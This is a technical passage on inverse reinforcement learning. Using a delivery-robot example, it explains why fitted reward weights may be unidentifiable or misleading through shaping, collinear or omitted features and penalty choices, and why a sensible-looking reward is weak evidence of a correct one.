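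The effect can be large. For example, suppose two routes each take 14 seconds and pass nobody. On the first, the robot moves for four seconds along an arc 10 metres from the goal and then heads straight in. On the second, it heads straight in until it is 1 metre away, circles the goal for four seconds and then finishes. With no weight on progress, the two routes are equally good. With a weight of +5 and γ = 0.9, progress contributes 21.4 to the first route and 31.9 to the second, so the reward strongly favours putting off the detour. To make the feature pure shaping, an analyst has to define it as d − γd′ instead.

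### When a list of weights has room for shaping

A potential can give any number to any state, but a linear reward with four features can't express most of the resulting bonuses. Shaping can enter a list of weights only if some combination u of the features, not zero on every step, satisfies

u·φ(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every possible step

We can then add any multiple of u to the weights without affecting the robot's choices. The condition is that the *span* of the features, which is the set of all rewards that some list of weights can produce, contains a nonzero shaping term. For the robot, u = (0, 0, 0, 1), which gives weight only to progress.

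When γ is 1, a quick way to apply the cycle rule is to add up a feature as the robot travels round a loop. Progress totals zero on every loop, but seconds, close passes and fixed combinations of the two do not. Features that record a *change* in the robot's position, such as altitude gained, need care because their total is the same for every trip between the same two places, so the data can't determine their weights.

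Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. They work with rewards that depend on the state and action, so a feature that depends on the next state enters as its average. With n states and m actions, let

- X be the matrix of features, with a row for each of the nm state-action pairs and a column for each feature,
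- E be m copies of the n × n identity matrix, stacked on top of each other,
- P be the nm × n matrix of transition probabilities.

Each column of E − γP is, up to its sign, the shaping term we get by giving one state a potential of 1 and all the others 0. Together, the columns span every possible shaping term. The condition is

rank [X, E − γP] = rank X + rank (E − γP)

The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, so the equation means that no combination of features is a shaping term unless it is zero everywhere. If the equation holds, unlimited data from a demonstrator with the usual entropy-based randomness determine the reward exactly. If the demonstrator also has to obey safety constraints, the constraints' cost columns are appended to E − γP. Without such constraints, the equation is also necessary for this as long as the weights can take any value. If it fails, some nonzero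 combination of features is a shaping term, and adding any multiple of it to the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

The condition concerns the reward, not the weights. Metres and seconds have identical columns in X, so rank X counts them once. A feature set that includes both can therefore meet the condition, even though many different weight lists produce the same reward.

Checking the rank also gives only a yes or no, so it can't show when a weight is only barely determined. Suppose a corridor has one cell 2 metres from the goal and another 1 metre from it, with γ = 0.9. Shaping can almost imitate progress here. For the last step to earn 1, the nearer cell needs a potential of −1, and for the step before it to earn 1, the farther cell needs −1.9. But a step back from the nearer cell to the farther one then earns −0.71, while its progress is −1, and waiting in the farther cell earns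 0.19 instead of 0. Since no potential fits all the steps, the condition holds and the data determine the weight on progress, but only through these small mismatches. With a realistic amount of data, the estimate would probably be very imprecise.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to limit shaping is to assume that the reward depends only on the agent's state. Shaping then keeps the reward independent of the action only if the average potential of the next state is the same for every action. If the actions lead to sufficiently different states, only a constant potential meets this requirement, and the data determine the reward up to a constant.

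Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) also express this as a rank condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. T_a is the matrix of transition probabilities for action a. They subtract the matrix of each remaining action from that of the first action and stack the differences. The stacked matrix must have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states.

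The condition can fail in ordinary systems. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe systems that move through groups of states in a fixed rotation. A robot would do this if it endlessly patrolled a floor of black and white tiles and each step took it to a tile of the other colour. With γ = 0.9, adding 10 to the reward of every black tile and subtracting 11.1 from every white one would not change the robot's behaviour, because a penalty of 11.1 one step later is discounted to about 10 and cancels the bonus. A reviewer shown this reward would conclude that the robot prefers black tiles. If the robot could also wait on a tile, its behaviour would show whether it does.

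Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, relies on the state-only assumption. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of a learned policy, and it builds the classifier's score from two learned functions:

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term h is meant to absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward. For W2, h could absorb the +5 on progress, since progress depends on two successive states and g depends on only one. But the split is meaningful only if the true reward depends on the state alone. The original guarantee also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that a chain of links connects any two states, where two states are directly linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. On the tiled floor, no chain of links connects a black tile to a white one, so g could still contain the spurious 10 and −11.1.

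Restricting the reward helps much less if it may still depend on the action as well as the state. Skalse and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, every potential is available again because the action determines the next state. They also caution that restricting the reward in this way makes an assumption about the demonstrator that may not be warranted. If the robot's true reward penalizes sharp turns, a state-only g cannot properly represent that penalty.

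### Freedom beyond shaping

Skalse and colleagues use the term *S′-redistribution* for changing the rewards of an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. It also allows any reward for transitions that can't happen. Like shaping, it can change a list of weights. In the first section's example, somebody is standing in the corridor half the time. Suppose the list has one feature for meeting a person there and another for entering the corridor. Weights of −3 and 0 then lead to the same behaviour as weights of 0 and −1.5, but the first list suggests that the robot avoids people and the second that it avoids the corridor. This freedom disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and action, because all the outcomes of an action then have the same reward.

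Skalse and colleagues prove that S′-redistribution and shaping are together the *only* changes that Boltzmann-noisy behaviour leaves open in one environment when β is known. Other kinds of data leave more or less open:

| Data from one environment | What remains free |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly optimal agent in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-noisy choices, β known | Shaping and S′-redistribution |
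| Noisy comparisons of whole routes, β known | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and the rewards of steps that no route can reach |
| Exact returns of whole routes | Shaping with zero potential at every starting point, and the rewards of steps that no route can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of routes, β known | Only the rewards of impossible steps |

Comparisons of partial routes are informative because the potentials at their ends don't cancel. With nobody nearby, three metres straight towards the goal and three metres along an arc around it are both worth −3 under W1, but under W2 the first is worth 15 more. Asking people to compare such fragments could therefore determine the weight on progress, but only if they judged the fragment itself. Many people would probably prefer the robot to end up nearer the goal even if they cared only about time and close passes,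 and the weights inferred from their answers would then include the shaping again.

For a perfectly optimal agent, the set of possible rewards is much larger. Skalse and colleagues define an *optimality-preserving transformation* from R₁ to R₂ by the existence of some function Ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. In other words, we can choose any long-run value for each state, provided that the optimal actions achieve it and the others fall short. Nothing restricts *how far* they fall short.

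A reader of a weight list therefore can't be sure even of the exchange rate. Suppose we know that the weight on seconds is −1 and that the robot always takes B over A. It accepts four extra seconds to avoid two close passes, so the weight on people could be −2.1 or −300. If it also refuses a clear detour that takes 18 seconds around the same two people, the weight must be between −4 and −2. Only choices between routes that the robot values almost equally would narrow the range further.

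Some demonstrators fall between the perfectly optimal agent and the Boltzmann-noisy one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the result for Boltzmann-noisy behaviour depends on noise that gives every action some probability. Under other models of randomness, an agent may never take certain actions, and the rewards for those actions could be lower by any amount without changing what it does.

Safety constraints have a similar effect. One of the paper's examples is a choice between two actions worth 0 and 2, the same lead that route B has over route A. Without constraints, the agent would take the better action 88% of the time, but a rule limits it to 75%. An analyst who doesn't know about the rule infers a lead of 1.1, while one who does can infer only that the lead is at least 1.1, because any larger lead would also produce 75%. If building managers restrict how often the robot can use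 route B, the robot's weight on people may look much smaller than it is.

### Fixing the potential by assumption

Cao and colleagues describe the set of rewards that fit a noisy agent's policy π in a single formula. For *any* function V of the state, the reward

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

produces exactly that policy, with V as the agent's long-run value. The formula has one free number per state. In the earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions, these are the 100 numbers that the behaviour doesn't supply. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward that merely restates the action probabilities.

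Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods make a choice like this implicitly. A method that models an action's probability as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward in effect assumes that V is constant, and therefore that the demonstrator doesn't look ahead.

Economists usually choose openly. They pick one action in each state and assume that they know its payoff, which is often zero for an option such as doing nothing. Kang calls this the *anchor-action* assumption and credits the identification result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If a₀ is the anchor and its payoff is zero, the formula becomes

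V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − (1/β) log π(a₀|s)

This gives one linear equation for each unknown V(s), and the system has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Substituting V back into the first formula gives the reward of every other action.

But all these numbers depend on the anchor, and errors in it can grow. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the analyst assumes that waiting in place is worth 0 everywhere, when the robot actually loses 2 for each second it waits in a doorway, where it blocks people. The analyst's figure for waiting there is 2 too high, and the equations hold only if V in the doorway is 20 too high, because 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2. The reward for stepping into the doorway is then 18 too low, and the reward for stepping out is 20 too high. To the reviewer, the robot appears strongly averse to entering doorways and eager to leave them.

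The errors can't be detected from the fit, because they form a shaping term and leave the predicted behaviour exactly right. An anchor that is wrong by the same amount in every state does less harm, because it shifts all the rewards by that amount, which makes no difference in a task that never ends. An anchor is more harmful when its true payoff varies from state to state, as the payoff of doing nothing often does.

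### Evidence from several environments

More varied data can take the place of an assumption. Cao and colleagues prove that if two noisy agents have the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics, their policies together can determine the reward up to a constant. The two settings have to differ enough for no function of the state and action, except a constant, to be a shaping term in both. Rolland and colleagues give an equivalent test that is easier to compute. Let B₁ and B₂ be the matrices E − γP for the two settings. Then the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if

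rank [B₁, B₂] = 2n − 1

The corridor shows how a second discount factor helps. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 for each step forward was a shaping term if the step back earned −0.71. At γ = 0.5, the same forward bonuses require the step back to earn +0.25. A fixed set of bonuses can't meet both requirements, so adding it to the reward would have changed how at least one of the agents behaved.

Shaping preserves the optimal policies under *any* dynamics, but new dynamics can still help if the reward depends only on the state and action, as these results assume. The average of γΦ(s′) changes with the dynamics, and a reward of this kind can't change with it. But if the reward includes features of the next state, the shaping term adapts to each new environment. The robot's progress feature depends on the next state, so in any new building a weight of +5 would still add five times the starting distance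 to every route that reaches the goal. Reviewers shouldn't assume that a weight is meaningful just because the data came from many places.

For linear rewards, Rolland and colleagues combine the two approaches. If X contains d linearly independent features, the matrix to check is

M = [B₁, B₂, 0; B₁, 0, X]

where the semicolon separates the upper row of blocks from the lower one. M has 2n + d columns, and it loses one rank for each independent reward that is a shaping term in both settings *and* a combination of the features. If some combination of features gives the same reward everywhere, the data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of M is 2n + d − 1. If no combination does, a rank of 2n + d is enough to recover the reward exactly, and with it the weights, because the features are independent. The fewer features there are, the easier it is to meet the condition.

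Observing a single agent can sometimes be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the agent works to a deadline. Future rewards count for less as the deadline approaches, so comparing the agent's behaviour at different times separates immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues show that this works if the reward doesn't change over time and the analyst knows what the final state is worth. The agent must also be able to reach every state in some common number of steps, and its possible plans must divide its time between the states in sufficiently varied ways. In studies by Amin and colleagues, the learner chooses the environments in which it watches the demonstrator. According to Cao and colleagues, this recovers a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale.

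Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show why the effort can be worthwhile. For rewards that depend on the state and action, they prove that a recovered reward is guaranteed to work under all slightly different dynamics and all limits on the safety costs only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. But the methods above need two agents with the *same* reward and known discount factors, which are demanding assumptions to make about people. They also need accurate dynamics. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank, and Cao and colleagues note that when the two settings barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies can greatly affect the recovered reward.

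Some weights remain undetermined however many experts we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous* variable, which changes over time in a way that depends only on its own previous value, not on the agent's actions. Suppose the variable is rain, and the patrolling robot earns an extra 10 for every second of it. All the robot's policies gain equally, in every building and at every discount factor, because it can't make the rain start or stop. A weight of +10 on rain is therefore compatible with any behaviour. The robot's choices can reveal a weight involving rain only if the feature combines rain with something the robot controls, such as being outdoors while it rains.

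## Correlated features and weights the data cannot separate

Shaping accounts for the +5 on progress in W2 = (−3, +2, −3, +5), but not for the −3 on metres or the +2 on seconds, whose true weights are 0 and −1. These errors arise because metres and seconds are *collinear*, meaning they move together in the data. If we lower the weight on metres by 3 and raise the weight on seconds by 3, a 14-metre route, which takes 14 seconds, loses 42 and gains 42. Equal and opposite shifts of 0.5 or 1,000, in either direction, would fit the data exactly as well. Either weight can therefore change sign without changing the predicted choices.

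### Null directions

With a linear reward, the difference between the returns of two routes is w·d, where d is the difference between their feature totals. For B minus A, d = (4, 4, −2, 0). Let D be the matrix with one such row for every pair of routes that the robot chose between. The weight lists w and w + v then predict the same choices throughout the data exactly when

Dv = 0

A nonzero v that satisfies this equation is a *null direction* of D. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves that, for choices between pairs of items, the data determine the weights if and only if the feature differences span the whole space. Two lists of weights give the same probability for every pair only if they give the same w·d for every row d of D, so the difference between the lists must be perpendicular to every row. If the rows span the whole space, only the zero vector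 is perpendicular to all of them. Otherwise some nonzero vector is, and we can add any multiple of it to the true weights without changing the probabilities.

In the robot's data every row has the form (a, a, b, 0), so D has rank 2 however many routes we observe. With four weights, that leaves two null directions, which we can write as (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The difference between W2 and W1 is (−3, 3, 0, 5), which is −3 times the first plus 5 times the second. The data do determine the weight on people and the sum of the weights on metres and seconds, because neither changes along a null direction.

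The same algebra explains the wrong sign in the two-feature fit to routes A and B. In that fit, D has the single row (4, −2) for seconds and people, so (1, 2) is a null direction. The fitted weights (+0.4, −0.2) are the true weights (−1, −3) plus 1.4 times (1, 2).

A null direction can involve more than two features, or only one. Suppose an analyst records seconds in corridors, seconds in the lobby and their total. Adding 1 to the weights on corridor and lobby seconds and subtracting 1 from the weight on total seconds changes no route's reward, although no two of the three features need be strongly correlated. A table of pairwise correlations can therefore miss the problem. A feature that is the same for every option, such as passing through a doorway that all the routes share, has a null direction of its own. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) lists features that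 stay constant or rare during training among the things that demonstrations leave underspecified.

A computer can easily check for exact null directions. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) gives a rank test for linear utilities and shows that the data pass it exactly when the design matrix is positive definite. For the robot, this means DᵀD has no zero eigenvalues. The paper also points out that the comparisons don't have to link all the options together, since the options share the same weights. Choices from two buildings can count towards the same rank even if no robot ever chose between a route in one and a route in the other.

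### A third option

Unlike rescaling or shaping, moving weight between metres and seconds leaves the best route unchanged only while the robot travels at 1 metre per second. Suppose the robot can also wait 5 seconds for the people to move out of the way and then take the short route (option C).

| | Metres | Seconds | People | Return under W1 | Return under W2, without progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
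| Route A | 10 | 10 | 2 | −16 | −16 |
| Route B | 14 | 14 | 0 | −14 | −14 |
| Option C | 10 | 15 | 0 | −15 | 0 |

Under W1 the robot still prefers B. W2 matches W1 exactly on A and B but scores C 14 higher than B, so a robot with these weights would choose B over C about once in 1.2 million trials. W2 also gives the robot 2 for every second it stands still, so it would do better to wait 10 seconds than 5, and best never to set off. It would even gain by moving slower than two-thirds of a metre per second, because at those speeds the reward for time outweighs the penalty for distance.

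A few observed choices between B and C would expose this. They add to D the row (−4, 1, 0, 0), which is not perpendicular to (1, −1, 0, 0). If the robot takes B over C 73% of the time, as W1 predicts, then C's return is 1 lower than B's. The only weights on metres and seconds that satisfy this and sum to −1 are 0 on metres and −1 on seconds, so new kinds of choices can resolve collinearity. The weight on progress remains free because C ends at the goal like the other routes, and more trips to the same goal would never resolve the shaping.

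If the robot's motor had only one speed and no way to pause, W1 and W2 would be equivalent everywhere in this building, and the difference between them would matter only if somebody changed the motor. Rolland and colleagues' theorem on linear rewards requires the features to be linearly independent over all possible states and actions. If the robot can wait, its features meet this requirement even if nobody has recorded it waiting.

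The inferred weights therefore depend on which options the analyst assumes the robot had. If the robot could have waited and never did, that is strong evidence against W2. But if the controller had no waiting mode and the analyst still includes C among the options, the fitted weights have to account for the robot never waiting. Weights of +1 on metres and −2 on seconds do so quite well, because they leave routes A and B unchanged and put C 6 behind B. Covering distance now appears to be rewarding in itself. Tran and colleagues describe the same difficulty with road users, where analysts don't observe which paths a traveller considered and can bias the estimates by generating the sets of alternatives themselves.

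### Features that almost coincide

Features are rarely exactly collinear outside invented examples. More often, two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, so the data determine both weights in principle, but the estimates are very imprecise.

Suppose the robot runs slightly faster on some floors than on others. It makes 400 choices, each between two routes that pass the same number of people but differ in length by 1 metre. For half of the choices the extra metre takes 0.9 seconds, and for the other half it takes 1.1 seconds. D now has full rank for metres and seconds. Under the true weights, the robot takes the shorter route 71% of the time when the extra metre takes 0.9 seconds and 75% of the time when it takes 1.1 seconds. We can use only this gap of 4 percentage points to work out how to divide the penalty between metres and seconds, and with 200 choices in each half, the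 gap has a standard error of more than 4 points.

As a result, the estimated sum of the two weights would usually fall within about 0.2 of −1, while the estimated weight on seconds could fall anywhere between −3.2 and +1.2. It would be positive in roughly one sample in five. Any error in the weight on seconds would come with an almost equal and opposite error in the weight on metres. We would need about 40,000 choices to estimate the weight on seconds as precisely as the sum.

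Statisticians know this effect from ordinary regression. If two features have a correlation of r, the variance of each weight is

1 / (1 − r²)

times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This number is the *variance inflation factor*. In the example r is about 0.995, so the factor is about 100 and the standard error about 10 times larger. The formula carries over only approximately to choice models, where some choices are more informative than others, but the mechanism is the same.

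A model can fit well even when its weights are unreliable. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a brain-imaging study that fitted weighted features to responses to 96 images, notes that correlations between features make the weights less stable but don't reduce the model's performance. In the example, with weights of −1.5 on metres and +0.5 on seconds, the robot's predicted choices would be off by only about 3 percentage points. The same weights would give option C a return of −7.5 and route B a return of −14, so the robot would nearly always wait.

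Separate error bars for each weight help, but they don't show that when one weight is overestimated, the other is underestimated. A reviewer who sees wide bars on both metres and seconds may conclude that the effect of a longer trip on the robot's reward is unknown, when the data determine it quite precisely.

### How the fitting method chooses

Even when D has null directions, an IRL program usually prints a single list of weights. Which of the equally good lists it prints depends on details that a reader never sees.

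Many programs add a penalty on large weights. An *L2* penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If the data require the weights on metres and seconds to sum to −1, the sum of squares is smallest when each is −0.5, so this penalty splits the weight equally. An *L1* penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values, and it tends to keep one of the two features and set the other to zero. Here the penalty is the same for (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.3, −0.7), since the absolute values sum to 1 in each case, so the result depends on the algorithm. A common one starts from zero and adjusts one weight at a time, so the feature that comes earlier in the file takes the whole weight and leaves nothing for the other to explain. The results below ignore the slight shrinkage that any penalty causes and use a weight of −3 on people throughout.

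| Outcome | Metres | Seconds | Route B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, keeps seconds (same as W1) | 0 | −1 | −14 | −15 |
| L2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −14 | −12.5 |
| L1, keeps metres | −1 | 0 | −14 | −10 |
| W2, without progress | −3 | +2 | −14 | 0 |

A reviewer would probably object to W2 and approve any of the other lists, because a robot could reasonably avoid long distances, long trips or both. But B beats C only if seconds account for more than 80% of the combined penalty. Penalties remove the odd signs but don't make the list more likely to be right about waiting.

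The choice of units also affects how the weight is divided. With time in minutes instead of seconds, the weight on time has to be 60 times larger to have the same effect, so both kinds of penalty put nearly all the weight on distance in metres. With distance in feet and time in seconds, the weight per foot is only about −0.3, and the penalties again put most or all of the weight on distance.

In a Bayesian fit, a *prior* does the same job as a penalty. Suppose the analyst gives the weights on metres and seconds independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Once the data fix their sum at −1, each weight has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. A million more routes at 1 metre per second would not change these numbers, because the data never update the prior along a null direction.

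Without a penalty or a prior, the starting point determines which of the equally well-fitting weight lists the fit returns. Metres and seconds always have the same gap between their observed and predicted totals, so fitting moves their weights by the same amount and the difference between the two weights never changes. Progress has no gap, so its weight stays at its starting value. A fit that starts from zero therefore ends at (−0.5, −0.5, −3, 0), which is equivalent to projecting the null directions out of the list. A fit that starts from −2.5 on metres, +2.5 on seconds, 0 on people and +5 on progress ends at exactly W2.

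The same thing happens in larger models. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) trained neural networks on comparisons in which an irrelevant feature was correlated with the relevant one. With three of their four algorithms, the learned reward fairly often followed the irrelevant feature. Each algorithm's performance depended largely on how often this happened across five random seeds.

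### Ten runs with known weights

Few papers report how much recovered weights vary from run to run. An early exception is *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020), in which Bica, Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor deciding when to treat a tumour. The true reward weights were −0.3 for tumour volume and −0.7 for side effects. They generated 10,000 patient histories from this doctor and trained each of several IRL methods 10 times, starting from random weights.

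The paper's own method, which corrects for the influence of past symptoms on both treatment and outcome, came closest to the true weights. A simpler method that also used patients' histories found the correct trade-off, with more weight on side effects, but its weights varied much more between runs. A third method, which used only current observations, failed to recover the weights.

The simpler history-based method correctly predicted 77.8% of the doctor's actions, not much worse than the best method's 81.8%. A reader who judged them by accuracy would have had little reason to trust one method's weights much more than the other's.

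The simulation's equations make the weights hard to separate. Whenever a change in the treatment plan lowers tumour volume by 5 units, it raises side effects by 1 unit. The doctor's choices carry separate information about the two weights only because a patient's record ends early if the tumour disappears or either measure reaches its limit. Some of the variation may therefore come from near-collinearity, though the paper doesn't test this. The third method's failure has more to do with the missing history. All 10 runs seem to have used the same kind of very large data set, so their spread reflects the training process more than sampling variation. The spread would probably be wider with a few hundred real patients.

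### Changing the list of features

An analyst can often describe the same steps with different features. Suppose we replace metres and seconds with *seconds moving* and *seconds standing still*. At 1 metre per second, the weight on seconds moving is the sum of the old weights on metres and seconds, and the weight on seconds standing still is the old weight on seconds.

| | Moving | Standing still | People |
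|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| W2, without progress | −1 | +2 | −3 |

The rewards are the same as before, but the ambiguity now affects only one weight, on a feature that is zero throughout the data. A reviewer can therefore see that nothing in the data supports the +2. For any invertible matrix M, the features Mφ with weights (Mᵀ)⁻¹w give the same reward as the features φ with weights w. A weight therefore has meaning only relative to the other features the analyst chose, because it measures the effect of changing one feature *while the others stay the same*.

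The choice of features also changes the effect of a penalty. With the new features, an L2 penalty gives −1 to moving and 0 to standing still, because any nonzero weight on standing still would only increase the penalty. In the original features, this is −1 on metres and 0 on seconds, whereas the same penalty previously split the weight evenly between them.

When a method learns the features as well as the weights, the analyst may not know what each weight refers to. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests such a method on simulated behaviour with known weights that drift over time. Before comparing the recovered weights with the true ones, the paper has to re-express them in a different basis and then standardize them to remove shifts and changes of scale. A reviewer of real behaviour would not have the true weights to guide this conversion.

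**Omitted features** cause a different kind of error, because the data can then determine a misleading weight precisely. Suppose nobody counted the people, so seconds are the only feature. Route B takes 4 more seconds than route A and passes 2 fewer people, so each extra second comes with 0.5 fewer close passes, which is worth 1.5 to the robot. The fitted weight on seconds is therefore −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, which still puts B ahead by 2. This weight has the wrong sign, even though D has no null directions and the error bar will be narrow with enough trips.

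More generally, a feature's fitted weight is roughly its own weight plus, for each omitted feature, the omitted feature's weight times how much that feature tends to change with the recorded one. Omitted influences need not be preferences. Tran and colleagues imagine a commuter who bypasses a toll road, which could reflect a dislike of tolls, a school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, poor information, a gap in the GPS record or congestion. A flexible reward model can absorb all six explanations, and each will then appear as something the commuter wants.

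### What carries over from brain imaging

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar problem for years. They train linear classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing, then map the weights. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) names high correlations between the predictors as one reason these maps are hard to interpret.

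*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so the weights are 1 and −1. A reader who takes large weights as evidence of brain activity will wrongly conclude that both channels contain the signal. In another example, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the task twice the weight of the informative channel.

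The same pattern can occur with a robot that avoids people and ignores pillars. Suppose its sensor counts close passes to both, and the floor plan supplies a separate count of pillars. The robot's reward of −3 per person then equals −3 times the sensor count plus 3 times the pillar count. This +3 is the only pillar weight that fits, and every large sample will reproduce it, but a reviewer would conclude from it that the robot likes pillars.

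Haufe and colleagues also ran 100 simulations with 64 channels. The classifier's weights correlated with the true pattern of the signal at only 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. All three versions gave large weights to a corner of the grid where the signal was absent, consistently enough to pass a significance test. So a weight that is stable from sample to sample may still be misleading, and penalties at best reduce the problem.

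Beyond that point, the argument applies less well to rewards. Haufe and colleagues want to know where a signal is present, but a classifier's weights show how to extract it. A reader of a reward wants to know how the total changes when one feature changes and the rest stay the same, and a weight does measure that if the model is right. The +3 on pillars is correct in this sense, because one more pillar means one fewer person when the sensor count is fixed, but a reader who forgets that condition will misread the weight.

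Their remedy doesn't carry over either. It replaces each weight with a number based on how the channel varies together with the extracted signal, and in their simulations this raised the correlation with the true pattern to between 0.96 and 0.99. For the robot, the equivalent would be to compare the chosen routes with the rejected ones. When the robot takes B 88% of the time, its chosen routes last 13.5 seconds on average and its rejected ones 10.5. The remedy would therefore make the robot seem to prefer long trips, when it takes them only to avoid people. It also wouldn't help with metres and seconds, which would receive identical numbers. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods they discuss, including this one, can't separate collinear components.

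## How a wrong reward can look plausible

Suppose the fitting method had instead returned W3 = (−1, 0, −3, 0), as happens when an L1 penalty keeps the weight on metres and sets the weight on seconds to zero. W3 penalizes distance, penalizes close passes three times as heavily, and ignores everything else. A reviewer would find it harder to object to W3 than to W2. W3 also gives every route in the data exactly the same return as W1, the true reward, because the robot always covered one metre per second.

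But W3 has no penalty for time. Suppose the two people on route A will talk for an hour. If the robot waits for them to leave and then takes route A, the trip is worth −10 under W3, because standing still covers no distance. Route B is worth −14, so with β at 1 the robot waits 98% of the time. Under W1, the same wait subtracts 3,600 from the reward, and the robot should take route B.

### Truth and appearance

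We call a reward *right* if it leads to the same choices as the true reward in every environment where the robot's trips end at the goal, and *wrong* otherwise, even if it fits the observed data well. Either kind can look sensible or odd.

| | Looks sensible | Looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (0, −1, −3, 0), which is W1 | (0, −1, −3, −5) |
| Wrong | (−1, 0, −3, 0), which is W3 | (−3, +2, −3, +5), which is W2 |

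The list with −5 on progress is only W1 plus potential-based shaping, so a reviewer who rejects it wastes some of the analyst's time. Rejecting W2 is correct, although only its weights on metres and seconds are wrong. Approving W3 is the serious mistake, because nobody then has a reason to look further, and the error stays hidden until a robot is able to wait.

All four lists fit the observed routes equally well, so a reader can tell which column a list belongs to from how it looks, but can't tell which row from either its looks or its fit.

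### Why a sensible look is weak evidence

A model has *face validity* if it looks right to people who know the subject. The argument against relying on face validity for reward weights has three premises:

1. Reviewers mostly check the signs of the weights and their rough order.
2. Many wrong rewards have sensible signs and a sensible order.
3. Analysts choose features that experts expect to matter, so even a wrong list consists of sensible items.

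If these claims are true, wrong rewards will look sensible nearly as often as right ones, so a reviewer's approval is only weak evidence that a reward is right.

The claim that reviewers check the signs and order of the weights is an assumption, but a plausible one, because people rarely know much more than that. A building manager knows that delays are bad and that brushing past people is worse. She probably couldn't say whether the robot should give up three seconds or six to avoid a close pass. Even if she could, W3 might satisfy her. Under W3, the robot would take a 3-metre detour to avoid a close pass, which is the right figure for a robot moving at 1 metre per second.

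In the route example, many wrong rewards look plausible. To fit the data, the weights on metres and seconds must sum to −1. Any split of the −1 in which neither weight is positive has sensible signs and leaves the penalty for people as the largest. But the splits differ in how long the robot would wait for a clear corridor rather than take route B.

| Metres | Seconds | People | Longest wait the robot prefers to route B |
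|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | 4 seconds |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −3 | 8 seconds |
| −0.9 | −0.1 | −3 | 40 seconds |
| −1 | 0 | −3 | No limit |

W3 is an extreme case because only it would make the robot wait for an hour or more, but the milder errors are just as invisible.

The choice of features can also make a wrong weight look plausible. Longer routes take more time, so if a robot is trying to save time and the fit includes distance but not time, distance will get a negative weight even if the robot doesn't care about it. An expert who expected distance to matter will take the weight as confirmation.

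The value of reviewing a fitted reward depends mostly on how often wrong rewards look odd. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all fitted rewards are right, and that 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones look sensible. A sensible-looking reward then has a 60% chance of being right, up from 50% before the review. If only 10% of wrong rewards looked sensible, the chance would be 90%.

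Implausible weights do expose some gross errors. With the first set of figures, a reward that looks odd has an 80% chance of being wrong, so looking odd is much stronger evidence that a reward is wrong than looking sensible is that it is right.

The lists in the earlier sections partly support this reply. A reviewer would surely question the +0.4 on seconds that came from fitting only routes A and B, the +0.5 that came from leaving people out of the features, and the +0.25 and +0.75 that came from dividing W1 by its negative sum. A robot with any of these rewards would gain by taking longer, so the review would have prevented serious trouble. But the same reviewer would reject the +3 on pillars, which was correct given the sensor, and would approve W3.

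The reply also gets weaker once the analyst responds to the review. If a reviewer rejects W2, the analyst may rule out positive weights on seconds or penalize large weights. The next fit could then return W3 without any new observations, and its sensible signs would come from the method rather than the data.

### Rewards that predict well and behave badly

We can count failures of this kind only in tasks whose true reward we know. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early controlled study of three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

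For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it worse to varying degrees by replacing some or all of its actions with random ones. They used the true reward to pick the better run in every pair among 324 runs, which gave 52,326 preferences. A neural network learned a reward from these preferences. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

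| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, policy from learned reward | Success, policy from true reward | Learned reward's scores for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 277.2 and 124.0 |
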